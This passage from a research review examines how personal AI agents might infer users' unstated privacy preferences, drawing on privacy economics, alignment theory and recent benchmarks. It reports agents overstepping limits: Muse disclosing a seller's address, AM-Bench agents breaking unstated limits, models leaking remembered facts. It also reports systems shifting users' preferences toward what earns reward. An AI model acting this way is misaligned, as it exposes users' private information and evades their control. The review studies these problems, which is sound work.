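People often have no alternative because they must give up some privacy to get something they need. The woman could get a discount on medicine she had to buy only by using a pharmacy card that recorded her purchases. The same problem may explain why Baruh and colleagues found that worry about privacy predicted how much people share but not whether they use social networks. A worried user can easily post less, but she would struggle to find her friends on a more private network. Likewise, when a user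 connects her whole inbox to an agent because it offers nothing narrower, we learn little about how she feels about the messages in it.

The weakest assumption is probably that she would choose the same way elsewhere. The student in Garimella's study had let ChatGPT see a database password, but nobody would conclude that the student was happy for ChatGPT to share it with others. Likewise, the fact that the woman discussed her arthritis with a chatbot doesn't mean that a colleague may know about it.

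An economic model from Lin (2021) helps explain why the recipient matters so much. Lin separates a person's taste for privacy from the financial loss they expect if a company uses the information against them. A woman might not mind her pharmacist knowing about her arthritis but fear that an insurer would charge her more for it, even if her taste for privacy is the same in both cases.

Guo and colleagues asked people to imagine an assistant as the sender, and found that who passes on the information matters too. So even if the woman had told this colleague about other illnesses, she might not want her agent to do it for her.

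### Solove's reply and the case for behaviour

Solove, the critic of lists of sensitive data, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) that the paradox results from a mistake in reasoning, because the experiments and the surveys measure different things. People in an experiment decide about a particular risk, with particular data in a particular setting, while people in a survey say how much they value privacy in general. A woman can care a great deal about privacy and still, without contradiction, take the $12 card because she doesn't care who knows that she bought socks.

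He also rejects the idea that people who fail to protect their data don't care about it. He writes that managing one's own privacy is a "vast, complex, and never-ending project that does not scale". Someone with two hundred online accounts would have to study two hundred sets of settings, and study them again whenever the companies changed them.

Some evidence supports the distinction between general and specific attitudes. Dienlin and colleagues cite a study of 1,042 young Belgians in which general worry about privacy correlated at −0.29 with the intention to disclose personal information, while attitudes to disclosure itself correlated at 0.56. The study measured intentions, not behaviour, but it suggests that specific questions get more useful answers.

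But Solove's argument also limits what an agent can learn from surveys. If a choice in one setting is weak evidence of how much someone values privacy in general, then her general opinion is also weak evidence of what she would choose in one setting. The agent needs to know whether the woman would mind this colleague hearing about her arthritis, and what she told another colleague last month is better evidence of that than her answer to a survey.

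There are other good reasons to take behaviour seriously. A survey about privacy tends to encourage people to say that privacy matters, and they can say so without giving anything up, as they would have to in a real choice. The results of Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also slightly favoured past choices over written instructions.

Behaviour can also reveal how much people differ. Lin found that people's taste for privacy was worth, on average, only $0.14 to $2.37 per piece of demographic information, but some people valued their data more highly than the company did. An agent that ignored its user's behaviour and went by the average would serve these people badly. It would also be condescending to treat the openness of the man who blogs about his multiple sclerosis as a mistake for his agent to correct.

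The agent can, however, give some behaviour more weight than the rest. The six women who swapped their $12 card for the anonymous one had to notice the difference, act on it and give up $2, while the 56 who kept theirs didn't have to do anything. The man with the blog also made an effort, and he knew that strangers would read it. So an agent can learn a fair amount from what its user deliberately does to protect or share information, and much less from what she allows to happen.

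### What would make the agent right

To say that an agent judged its user's wishes correctly, we need something to compare its judgment with. It could be what she says, what she does, or what she would endorse after reflection.

If the agent goes by what its user says is sensitive, she can easily check whether it complied. But people's statements are often too broad. Taken literally, "My health is nobody else's business" would stop the agent from telling her doctor about a symptom, which she didn't mean. What people say can also depend on how they are asked. Kumar, Miller and Milne (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, studied requests to provide, keep or delete personal information, and found that the request itself can affect how people respond. An agent that asks "Shall I keep this?" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks "Shall I delete this?"

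If the standard is what a person does, she can never make a mistake about her own privacy. By that standard, Muse would have been right to give out Robb's address because he had chosen "always allow", and his later complaint would not matter.

An agent that learned from behaviour could also influence the behaviour it learns from. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy may value it less, so they accept offers for their data more readily and end up with even less. Suppose an agent shares a user's information freely and she gradually gives up objecting. If it treats her silence as approval, it will become more confident that sharing was the right choice.

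A better standard is what she would endorse after reflection, if she knew who would receive the information and what they could conclude from it. This standard explains why Robb could reasonably complain, and why a choice that Svirsky's participants made with the privacy settings in view deserves more weight than one they made without looking at them. Their preferences stayed the same through weeks of front-page news about Facebook, which suggests that at least some people have stable preferences for an agent to discover.

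The agent can't observe what she would endorse. It could explain the situation and ask her, but the explanation might persuade her instead of helping her think, as may have happened when Groschupp and colleagues showed people GPT-4o's reasons. She may also learn about a risk only years later. Cofone therefore wants the law to let people revisit earlier disclosures, for example through the right to be forgotten. That would help with data a company still holds, but not with a diagnosis a colleague already knows about.

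Reflection may not lead people to a single answer. The women in the mall knew the terms of both cards, but many of their choices still depended on which card they had received. More information about the cards would probably not have changed this.

One solution is to count a preference as settled only if the person would make the same choice however it was presented. By that test, about 10% of the women had a settled preference for the anonymous card, since that many chose it even when they started with the other one. About 48% had one for the extra $2, since that many gave up the anonymous card to get it. The remaining 42% or so had no settled preference. These figures assume that receiving a card never made anyone less likely to choose it.

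The best standard for an agent therefore seems to be what a person would endorse after reflection, however the question was worded. Her statements and behaviour are evidence of that, but either can be wrong. If she has no settled preference, the decision has to rest on something else, such as how much harm a disclosure could do. More people probably have a settled view about their colleagues knowing their diagnosis than about a $2 difference between gift cards, but none of these experiments measured that.

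The agent booking the trip may not need to find out. It can tell the colleague that she prefers a ground-floor room, which is true and lets her decide whether to explain why.

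## Inferring preferences that nobody has stated

An agent can sometimes avoid guessing what its user would mind, for example by asking for a ground-floor room without giving a reason. But often it has to guess, as when a buyer asks for an address. The agent must send it, withhold it or check with its user, and even deciding to check requires guessing what she wants. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, have studied for about a decade how to make such guesses. Their examples mostly involve robots, but the reasoning also applies to privacy.

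### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping someone as a game between a human and a robot. Both get the same score, which depends on how well things turn out for the human, but only the human knows how the scoring works. The robot starts with several guesses about the scoring, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as it watches what the human does. This setup is now usually called an assistance game.

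In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a robot watches someone and infers which goals best explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to make a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the goals it inferred from watching people get their morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for people explaining, demonstrating or answering questions.

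In an assistance game, the robot and the human share the same score. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, asking her may therefore be its best move, even if nobody programmed it to ask questions. The human also gains by teaching the robot what she wants, because they share the score.

In one example of teaching a robot what someone prefers, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working only for herself, she would make two paperclips. A robot that initially thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely would then estimate a paperclip's value at about 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 in the first round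 but gains 3.2 in the second.

So people who know that an agent is learning from them have a reason to choose differently. A user might refuse a harmless request just to teach the agent a rule. But most of what a personal agent reads was written before the agent existed. When the woman with arthritis emailed a colleague about her hands three years ago, she wasn't teaching anyone a rule about her health, and an agent that assumes she was will infer too much from the email.

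The theory also assumes that the human knows what she wants and that her preferences don't change. Many of the women with the gift cards apparently had no settled preference, so an agent couldn't learn one by watching them more closely.

### What a permission is evidence of

Even a direct instruction leaves much unstated. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her rule doesn't penalize it, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive into lava.

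The solution is to treat the rule as evidence of what Alice wants, but only for the settings she had in mind when she wrote it. The probability that she writes a particular rule is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how well the rule would serve her real wishes in those settings and β is how good she is at writing rules. On a map without lava, her rule works equally well whether she hates lava or doesn't care about it. The rule is therefore no evidence either way, and a cautious robot goes around any lava it meets. In simple simulations the robot reliably did so, but it did worse when it depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

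A seller who tells an agent, "You may use my Marketplace profile," is probably picturing the agent writing listings and answering questions about a keyboard.

| What the agent might do | Did the seller have it in mind? | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Copy his usual pickup terms into a new listing | Almost certainly | He agrees |
| Give his address to a buyer he has accepted | Probably, since a pickup address is for buyers | He probably agrees |
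| Give his address to a buyer the agent has accepted on its own | Probably not | Very little |
| Tell a buyer that he is at home | No | Nothing |

Read this way, the permission covers much of what Robb wanted from Muse but not what it did that evening. The method also resembles how people normally understand each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to hearing "some of the apples are red" and concluding that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. A user who says "you can tell the client about my diet" probably doesn't mean the rest of her medical history.

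The robot in the simulation knew which map Alice had been looking at, but an agent has to guess what its user was picturing. A company could make the guess easier by storing each permission with the task and screen that prompted it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several rules. The designer writes one for each setting, and the robot combines them as separate pieces of evidence. The designers in that work found this easier than writing one rule for everything, and it gave better results, which is another reason to let users set separate rules for contexts such as cooking and work.

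But caution about unfamiliar situations can also make an agent miss good outcomes. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid a pot of gold. The seller presumably didn't foresee a paramedic asking for his address either, and he would want the agent to give it. The researchers suggest that the robot ask follow-up questions in such cases.

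### What people leave behind

A user who has given no instructions has still arranged her files, accounts and messages in a certain way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a machine can learn from such arrangements, because people have usually shaped their surroundings to suit themselves before the machine arrives.

In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot goes around it. The algorithm considers the pasts that could have led to the present state of the room and finds the preferences that make this state most likely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example: a clean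 carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

A personal agent finds many traces of this kind, but most have more than one explanation.

| What the agent finds | If she minds | If she doesn't | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked folder | She wants nobody to open it | Her employer's software locks every folder | Whether her other folders are open |
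| A deleted thread | She regrets what she wrote | The app deletes everything after 30 days | Whether older threads are still there |
| A second email account | She keeps two parts of her life apart | She uses it for shop newsletters | Who writes to it |

Shah and colleagues tested a version of this problem with a toy train that moves by itself. Their algorithm correctly inferred that Alice didn't care where the train was, but only because they had told it how the train moves. An agent that doesn't know about an automatic deletion setting may conclude that its user has something to hide.

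Looking for the right explanation can be intrusive. To find out who writes to the second account, the agent has to look inside it. If it notices that she has deleted every message from one clinic and saves that to its memory, it has recorded a new sensitive fact about her when she was trying to remove some. Even if the agent correctly guesses that something is sensitive, it may not know whom she wants to keep from seeing it. She may have locked the folder because of her children and be happy for her accountant to read it.

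The worst mistakes probably come from things the user has left in the open. Shah and colleagues placed a vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice had never had a chance to break the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Personal files often give an agent just as little evidence of what their owner cares about. A woman who lives alone has no reason to lock a note about her pregnancy, because nobody else opens her laptop. Installing an agent that writes to other people exposes the note, but the missing lock shows only that she didn't need one before.

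The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. An agent should likewise be unsure whether its user ever had a reason to protect a file, and should treat a lock as much better evidence of the user's preferences than the absence of one.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Every method so far needs a human model, meaning assumptions about how a person's choices relate to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI agent can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

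They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is her way of turning wants into actions, including all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is some planner that connects the two. Suppose a woman approves every request to share her calendar. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- She wants to share it, and she chooses what she wants.
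- She has no wishes about it, and she approves whatever appears.
- She wants to keep it private, and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and it then needs only a few more lines to add "and she wants whatever she does". Reversing both her wants and her planner also takes only a few lines, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because human biases are numerous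 and detailed.

Nobody would seriously believe that the woman is trying to defeat herself, because we already have views about what people want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these views normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest. Their result means only that somebody has to supply the assumptions.

For privacy, the assumptions matter even without far-fetched explanations, because a user who approves a request may not mind it or may not be paying attention, and both are ordinary. Suppose a user approves ten requests in a row. Beforehand, the agent thought it equally likely that she minds such requests and that she doesn't, and people who don't mind approve 90% of the time. The agent's conclusion should then depend on how often people who do mind approve anyway.

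| How often people who mind approve | Factor by which ten approvals shift the odds | Probability that she doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, because they are inattentive | (0.90/0.85)¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 | 64% |
| 50% | (0.90/0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 357 | 99.7% |
| 20%, because they read each request | (0.90/0.20)¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 million | Over 99.9999% |

Each row has the same ten approvals. With inattentive users, those approvals raise the agent's confidence to only 64%, and it would take 52 in a row to reach 95%. A single refusal after the ten would bring its confidence back down to about 54%. With careful users, the agent can be practically certain after ten approvals.

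The calculation also treats the ten clicks as separate decisions, but if she clicked through them all in five seconds, they may amount to one. Then even for a careful user, the factor would be only 4.5, which gives 82%.

Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the most common human model in alignment research, makes the first row impossible. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the value of the choice to the person and β runs from 0, for someone who chooses at random, to infinity, for someone who never makes a mistake. Under this model, a person who would rather refuse never approves more than half the time, however careless she is. An agent that used this model would therefore be at least 99.7% sure after ten approvals, unless its designers counted the effort of refusing as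 part of U.

But people who mind can easily approve more than half the time. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, paid testers approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, which is close to the first row. Researchers could use similar experiments to plant a request that almost anybody would mind, measure how often people approve it, and build that rate into the human model. This still requires assuming that the testers didn't want their files destroyed, which behaviour can't confirm, but the assumption is very safe. Finding a privacy request that everybody minds would be harder.

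An agent can also avoid settling on one explanation too early. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. A few actions could often be explained by several combinations of the three. People who saw the same actions gave a range of explanations, and the program could reproduce that range. A personal agent that works like this would record that its user either doesn't mind sharing her calendar or doesn't read the prompts, and would look for evidence of which is true.

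### Whether models ask

The agent can get such evidence by asking the right question. A seller would say yes to "May I share your address with buyers?" whether he is happy for any buyer to have it or only those he has approved. Asking "If I accept an offer while you're out, should I give the buyer your address?" would show which he prefers.

An agent can ask users about preferences they haven't stated, which researchers call active elicitation. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas introduced an early version for language models, GATE, in 2023. The model interviews the user with open questions or invented borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions people had written on their own. But in GATE the model was instructed to conduct an interview, whereas a personal agent in the middle of a task has to notice for itself that it is missing information.

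In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting a directory's permissions, and removed part of the instructions or made it vague to test whether agents would notice. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept within the intended limits | Did both |
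|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that didn't know the limits finished their tasks as often as agents with full instructions, but they always broke at least one limit when they finished. The researchers had made forbidden tools easy to access, so the 4.7% figure doesn't estimate how agents behave in ordinary use. Some of the limits may also have been hard to guess.

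Answering the agents' questions would have helped little when limits were missing, because the agents rarely asked any. Huang and colleagues estimated how often runs would have fully succeeded if every question had received a complete answer. Where the goal was missing, the share would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. Where the limits were missing, it would have reached only 3.2%. A likely reason is that agents can finish a task without knowing its limits, but get stuck without a goal. Unstated privacy preferences are missing limits. Muse could complete the sale without knowing whether Robb wanted to be asked.

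Agents can also notice that details are missing and carry on anyway. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents, which search the web and write reports. The agents often didn't notice the omission, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. They relied more on what they had learned in training, and their reports fitted the original questions less well, although the citations were as sound as before. An agent that fills in someone's missing privacy preferences this way will probably assume that she is like most people, which works only for users whose preferences are typical.

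Models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. In 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, which may be early enough for a report but too late for an email. Newer models have since replaced all three.

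Training helps agents decide when to ask and what to ask about. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It learned to prefer questions that users could answer, and asking more questions often didn't improve the results. In these tests, though, the researchers know the right answer because they removed the missing detail themselves. Training an agent to ask about privacy would require similar data about what people want, and how much the questions disrupt people also matters.

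### Preferences that the agent changes

So far the agent has been trying to infer preferences that existed before it acted, but an agent that talks to someone every day may also change what she wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing loses 100 points by his original standards, but each later one earns 100 points by his new standards. Over three steps the total is a gain of 100 points, so a system that maximizes the total, scoring each step by Bob's standards at the time, will convert him.

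Judging everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his wishes, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count. Each one either rewarded some influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system would often have to do nothing.

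Privacy preferences also change for good reasons, and how a preference came about can affect how an agent should treat it. After a divorce, a man might tell his agent never to mention his former wife, and two years later he might not care. An agent that still followed the old rule would withhold too much. But if the agent had brought her up every week until he stopped objecting, his new tolerance would be much weaker evidence of what he wants.

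In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how an agent's memory changes what people reveal. They built 300 simulated users from American census records, each with 24 personal attributes such as income, disability and citizenship. A language model played each user through 80 sessions with a helpful assistant. The assistant wrote summaries of the sessions in both conditions but could consult them in only one. The researchers then had a model infer the attributes from each full session record.

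With memory, the assistant's answers were better, but by the later sessions the record also revealed more about the user. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant assumes the user does shift work. The user confirms it and adds a detail, which also goes into the record. About 38% of the assistant's responses carried forward something from an earlier session. Users' opening messages revealed an attribute about equally often with and without memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5% of users' messages revealed one with memory, compared with 12.1% without.

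The process also reinforces itself. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as expected from the effect on the next message alone.

The simulated users had no good way to stop this. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the right answer, but the guess often stayed in the record if they left it alone. In a condition where users could not state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to talk about insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model became more likely to guess that a user was uninsured, so refusing exposed users who were uninsured and created a false record for those who were insured.

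The simulation measured only what users disclose, not what they would mind. But its results point to a problem for an agent that infers preferences from behaviour. The agent would count each confirmation as a sign that the user is comfortable talking about her health, even though its own remark prompted her to confirm. There is little evidence from real people. In a pilot with eight participants, the researchers could infer more new attributes about every participant when memory was on.

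The most effective remedy Kaneko and colleagues found was simply to tell the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm a user's attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models they tested, the record then revealed about as much as it did without memory, while the answers stayed as helpful and lost only some of their continuity with earlier sessions. Google has a similar rule that Gemini should avoid proactive assumptions about health. That rule may also limit what the record reveals, which would be a better reason for it than politeness.

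### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that difficulties like these come from trying to match people's preferences. They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, often while making a choice, and that these preferences shift with context, time and other people's opinions. A general-purpose assistant therefore has no single, stable set of preferences to match. In their view, it should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good human assistant does, and everyone with a stake in that role should help to agree on those standards.

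They suggest several such standards. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and is wary of carrying a preference from one context to another. If a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is better. It doesn't manipulate her, and it considers other people's interests.

This approach handles some of the earlier cases well. An assistant that wears down a man's objections until he stops complaining has done its job badly, whatever he says afterwards, so we don't have to decide which of his changing preferences counts. An assistant that reads a friend's confession in its user's inbox and passes it on because the user wouldn't mind has also done its job badly. The friend's wishes matter too, and a theory about satisfying the user leaves them out.

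But a role can't replace the user's preferences altogether. A good secretary mentions her employer's illness only if he wants people to know, so she has to find out whether he does. A blanket rule against mentioning illness would fail a man who blogs about his multiple sclerosis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants "still have to learn the preference of each user they assist", and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help. They also think that matching preferences is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh one thing against another.

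The two approaches are more compatible than the objection suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent can't infer its human model from behaviour, but the standards of a role can reasonably supply part of it. For example, a good secretary doesn't treat an employer's hurried nod as permission to discuss his health with clients. An agent following the same standard would give hurried approvals little weight, but it would still need to learn from its user whether the clients may know.

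## How well models infer what a person considers sensitive

An agent can infer what its user considers sensitive from general norms or from what that user has allowed and refused before.

Suppose the woman with rheumatoid arthritis has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, and her agent has to tell her manager that she will be late. An agent going by general norms would mention an appointment but not the diagnosis. But if she told the same manager about her arthritis last spring, an agent going by her own history might mention the diagnosis too.

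Models can infer fairly well what people on average consider private, but they don't always apply this when they write a message. The average is also little help in predicting what someone who differs from it considers private. A user's earlier decisions help a good deal more, provided she has made enough of them in similar situations.

### What most people consider private

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) compared models' ratings of privacy with people's. The researchers asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts came from ten collections, including company emails, medical questions, customer reviews and posts about mental health. Each person rated 20 texts, so each text received about 55 ratings. Thirteen models then rated all 250.

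People disagreed a lot about how sensitive each text was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their overall agreement was 0.39, and agreement between two people averaged 0.54. The larger models agreed strongly with the average rating of each text, but they agreed with individual people only about as well as another person did.

Averaging 55 ratings removes the differences between people, which makes this result less surprising. If half the raters give a text 1 and half give it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but no individual rating. The models also had no information about the raters, so they could hardly have predicted individual ratings better.

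Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models tended to rate texts as more private than people did, though the smallest models account for much of the difference. People's ratings averaged 2.4, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4.1, 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.6 for a very small Llama model. But for posts from a mental health forum, people averaged 3.2, no model averaged lower, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 4.5. An agent that overrates the privacy of such posts would often withhold too much when acting for someone who talks openly about their depression.

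The ratings also don't specify who would receive the text, which an agent usually knows. Without that information, participants seem to have answered different questions. One marked every text harmless if its writer could not be identified, whatever it contained, while another judged how embarrassed the writer would be if the text were not anonymous.

### Norms in the middle of a task

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested models on writing messages with someone's personal facts in memory, which is harder than rating a finished text. They invented ten people and gave a model about 147 facts about each, in the format ChatGPT uses for its memories. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person. One invented man, Douglas Perry, earns $72,000 and has mild hypertension. His financial adviser needs to know his income but not his blood pressure, and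 his doctor needs the reverse.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% is the share of facts that appeared in at least one message where they didn't belong, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. The share of messages that contained a leak is a different measure. With GPT-5, 0.1% of facts had leaked after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, 25.1% had leaked.

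Rare leaks add up quickly. If a fact has probability p of leaking in each message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.25%, that is about 10% after 40 messages and 39% after 200. GPT-5's leaks grew more slowly than this, presumably because some facts leaked repeatedly and others never did. Still, a user who finds nothing wrong in a few of her agent's emails has learned little about what it will reveal over a year.

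Some leaks were glaring, such as a message that gave an emergency room the size of a withheld bonus and another that gave a personnel department the case number of a divorce. More often, the model chose the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it didn't need.

A model also produced the labels that define a leak. Ten people with 147 facts and 46 tasks each make nearly 68,000 fact-task pairs, which would be expensive for people to judge. The researchers instead had GPT-5 judge each pair ten times as each of three characters drawn from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a fundamentalist who guards privacy closely, a pragmatist, and someone unconcerned. They kept only the pairs on which all 30 judgments agreed, which left about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold for the average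 task. The other 56 or so counted as ambiguous and did not affect the score.

Requiring unanimity makes the labels fairly convincing, since hardly anyone would want a personnel department to have that case number. But GPT-5 played all three characters and no human judged the pairs, so the agreement doesn't show that three kinds of people would agree. The method also discards the cases where people differ, so it can't show whether a model can infer what a particular user considers sensitive.

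GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so its own judgments set the standard for its score. That probably helped it, but it still leaked a quarter of the facts it had labelled as inappropriate. Its main problem was therefore probably failing to apply the norms while doing another task, rather than not knowing them.

The true leak rates may be higher than reported, because a fact counted as leaked only if the message stated it in full. When Fujita and colleagues tested declared limits, most violations were answers that revealed part of a fact.

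GPT-5 leaked fewer facts when it was instructed to include only what was strictly required, but it also left out more of the needed ones. The table suggests that better models can partly avoid this trade-off, since GPT-5 shared about as many needed facts as Qwen-3 32B and leaked far fewer unneeded ones.

### Newer models and misplaced preferences

Newer models than these still bring up facts where they don't belong. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on cases where a memory from one part of a user's life might affect an answer about another. The memory affected the answer in 56.2% of cases on average. The cases were built to provoke this mistake, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. An irrelevant memory in a private answer also isn't a disclosure unless someone else,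 such as a colleague, can see the screen.

One remedy is to give the model only the memories that resemble the question. This cut the leak rate to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of the cases that called for one, up from 23.3%. Grouping the memories under headings such as "health" and "finance" worked better overall. It reduced the leak rate by only 8.8 percentage points, but the models became slightly better at using helpful memories. One of the disabled participants in Taheri and colleagues' interviews did something similar by hand with separate personas. Both methods have trouble with facts that belong in more than one group.

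An agent can also apply a user's preferences where they don't suit. A user may like jokes in her agent's replies but not in its letter to a court. *BenchPreS* (2026) gives models a set of remembered preferences and a message to write to someone else. On average, about two of the preferences suit the message and three don't. The models that followed suitable preferences most reliably also applied more of the unsuitable ones, and neither reasoning nor careful instructions fully solved this.

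According to *BenchPreS*, models seem to treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere. Privacy rules such as "my clients may know about my diet" are preferences too. If so, a model that gets better at obeying its user's privacy rules may also become more likely to apply them in situations the user never intended.

*PiSAs* (2026) tests systems of agents that serve several users at once, including one run by GPT-5.6 Sol. A run fails if the system reveals something irrelevant to the task, shows information to a user who shouldn't have it, or misses something the task needs. Information that reached the wrong user was more often needed for the task than irrelevant to it. A couple's shared agent could make the same mistake by putting the date of a surprise party in the right calendar entry but letting the wrong person see it.

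### How training improves and damages this skill

*It Takes Two* (2026) presents SelfCI, a method in which a model learns from two versions of itself. One version has explanations of why the task needs certain facts, and the other has explanations of why certain facts should be left out. The model writes these explanations, but the training data specifies which facts are needed and which should be left out.

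The model then learns to favor words that both versions give a high probability. The target probability of each next word is proportional to A^λ × D^(1−λ), where A and D are the probabilities from the two versions and the weight λ is normally 0.5. The following example shows how this might work for a message to Perry's financial adviser, using invented numbers and whole phrases instead of single words.

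| Next phrase | Version focused on the task | Version focused on privacy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| His income | 60% | 40% | 61% |
| His blood pressure | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 58% | 30% |

His income stays likely because both versions accept it. His blood pressure becomes unlikely because one version almost rules it out.

With SelfCI, the share of facts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked after 48 tasks on *CIMemories* fell from about 26% to under 5%. On the method's own test, the model shared needed facts almost as often as before, which suggests that it didn't reduce leaks just by saying less. The share of answers on that test that included everything needed and nothing else rose from 36% to 55%, so the model still got nearly half of them wrong. The main tests used models far smaller than those behind commercial agents. The training data was synthetic, with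 a clear label on each fact, so the models learned general norms rather than any individual's wishes.

Ordinary training can damage the same skill. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 3,000 examples of office work, such as scheduling meetings and finding documents. In one version, the assistant asked before it looked in emails or files. In the other, it used whatever it could reach without asking. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither contained an improper disclosure.

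The researchers then tested the models on 493 unrelated scenarios in which an agent has to decide what it may share. The models that had learned to ask lost less than 1.5% of their original accuracy, while those that had learned to go ahead lost 70.2% on average. On CIMemories the loss was smaller, about 15%.

Training on real conversations had the same effect, but milder. Two models lost between 17% and 24% of their accuracy after training on emotional conversations or customer support, but almost none after training on school mathematics. Their scores on tests of common sense and of refusing harmful tasks barely changed, so a company that ran only those tests would not notice the drop in accuracy.

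Goel and colleagues used GPT-4.1, older OpenAI models and a small Llama model, and newer models may be more robust. But a company that sells a personal agent has a reason to train it to act without asking, since people buy agents to save themselves trouble. The results suggest that the company should repeat its privacy tests after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to privacy.

### Predicting one person's decisions

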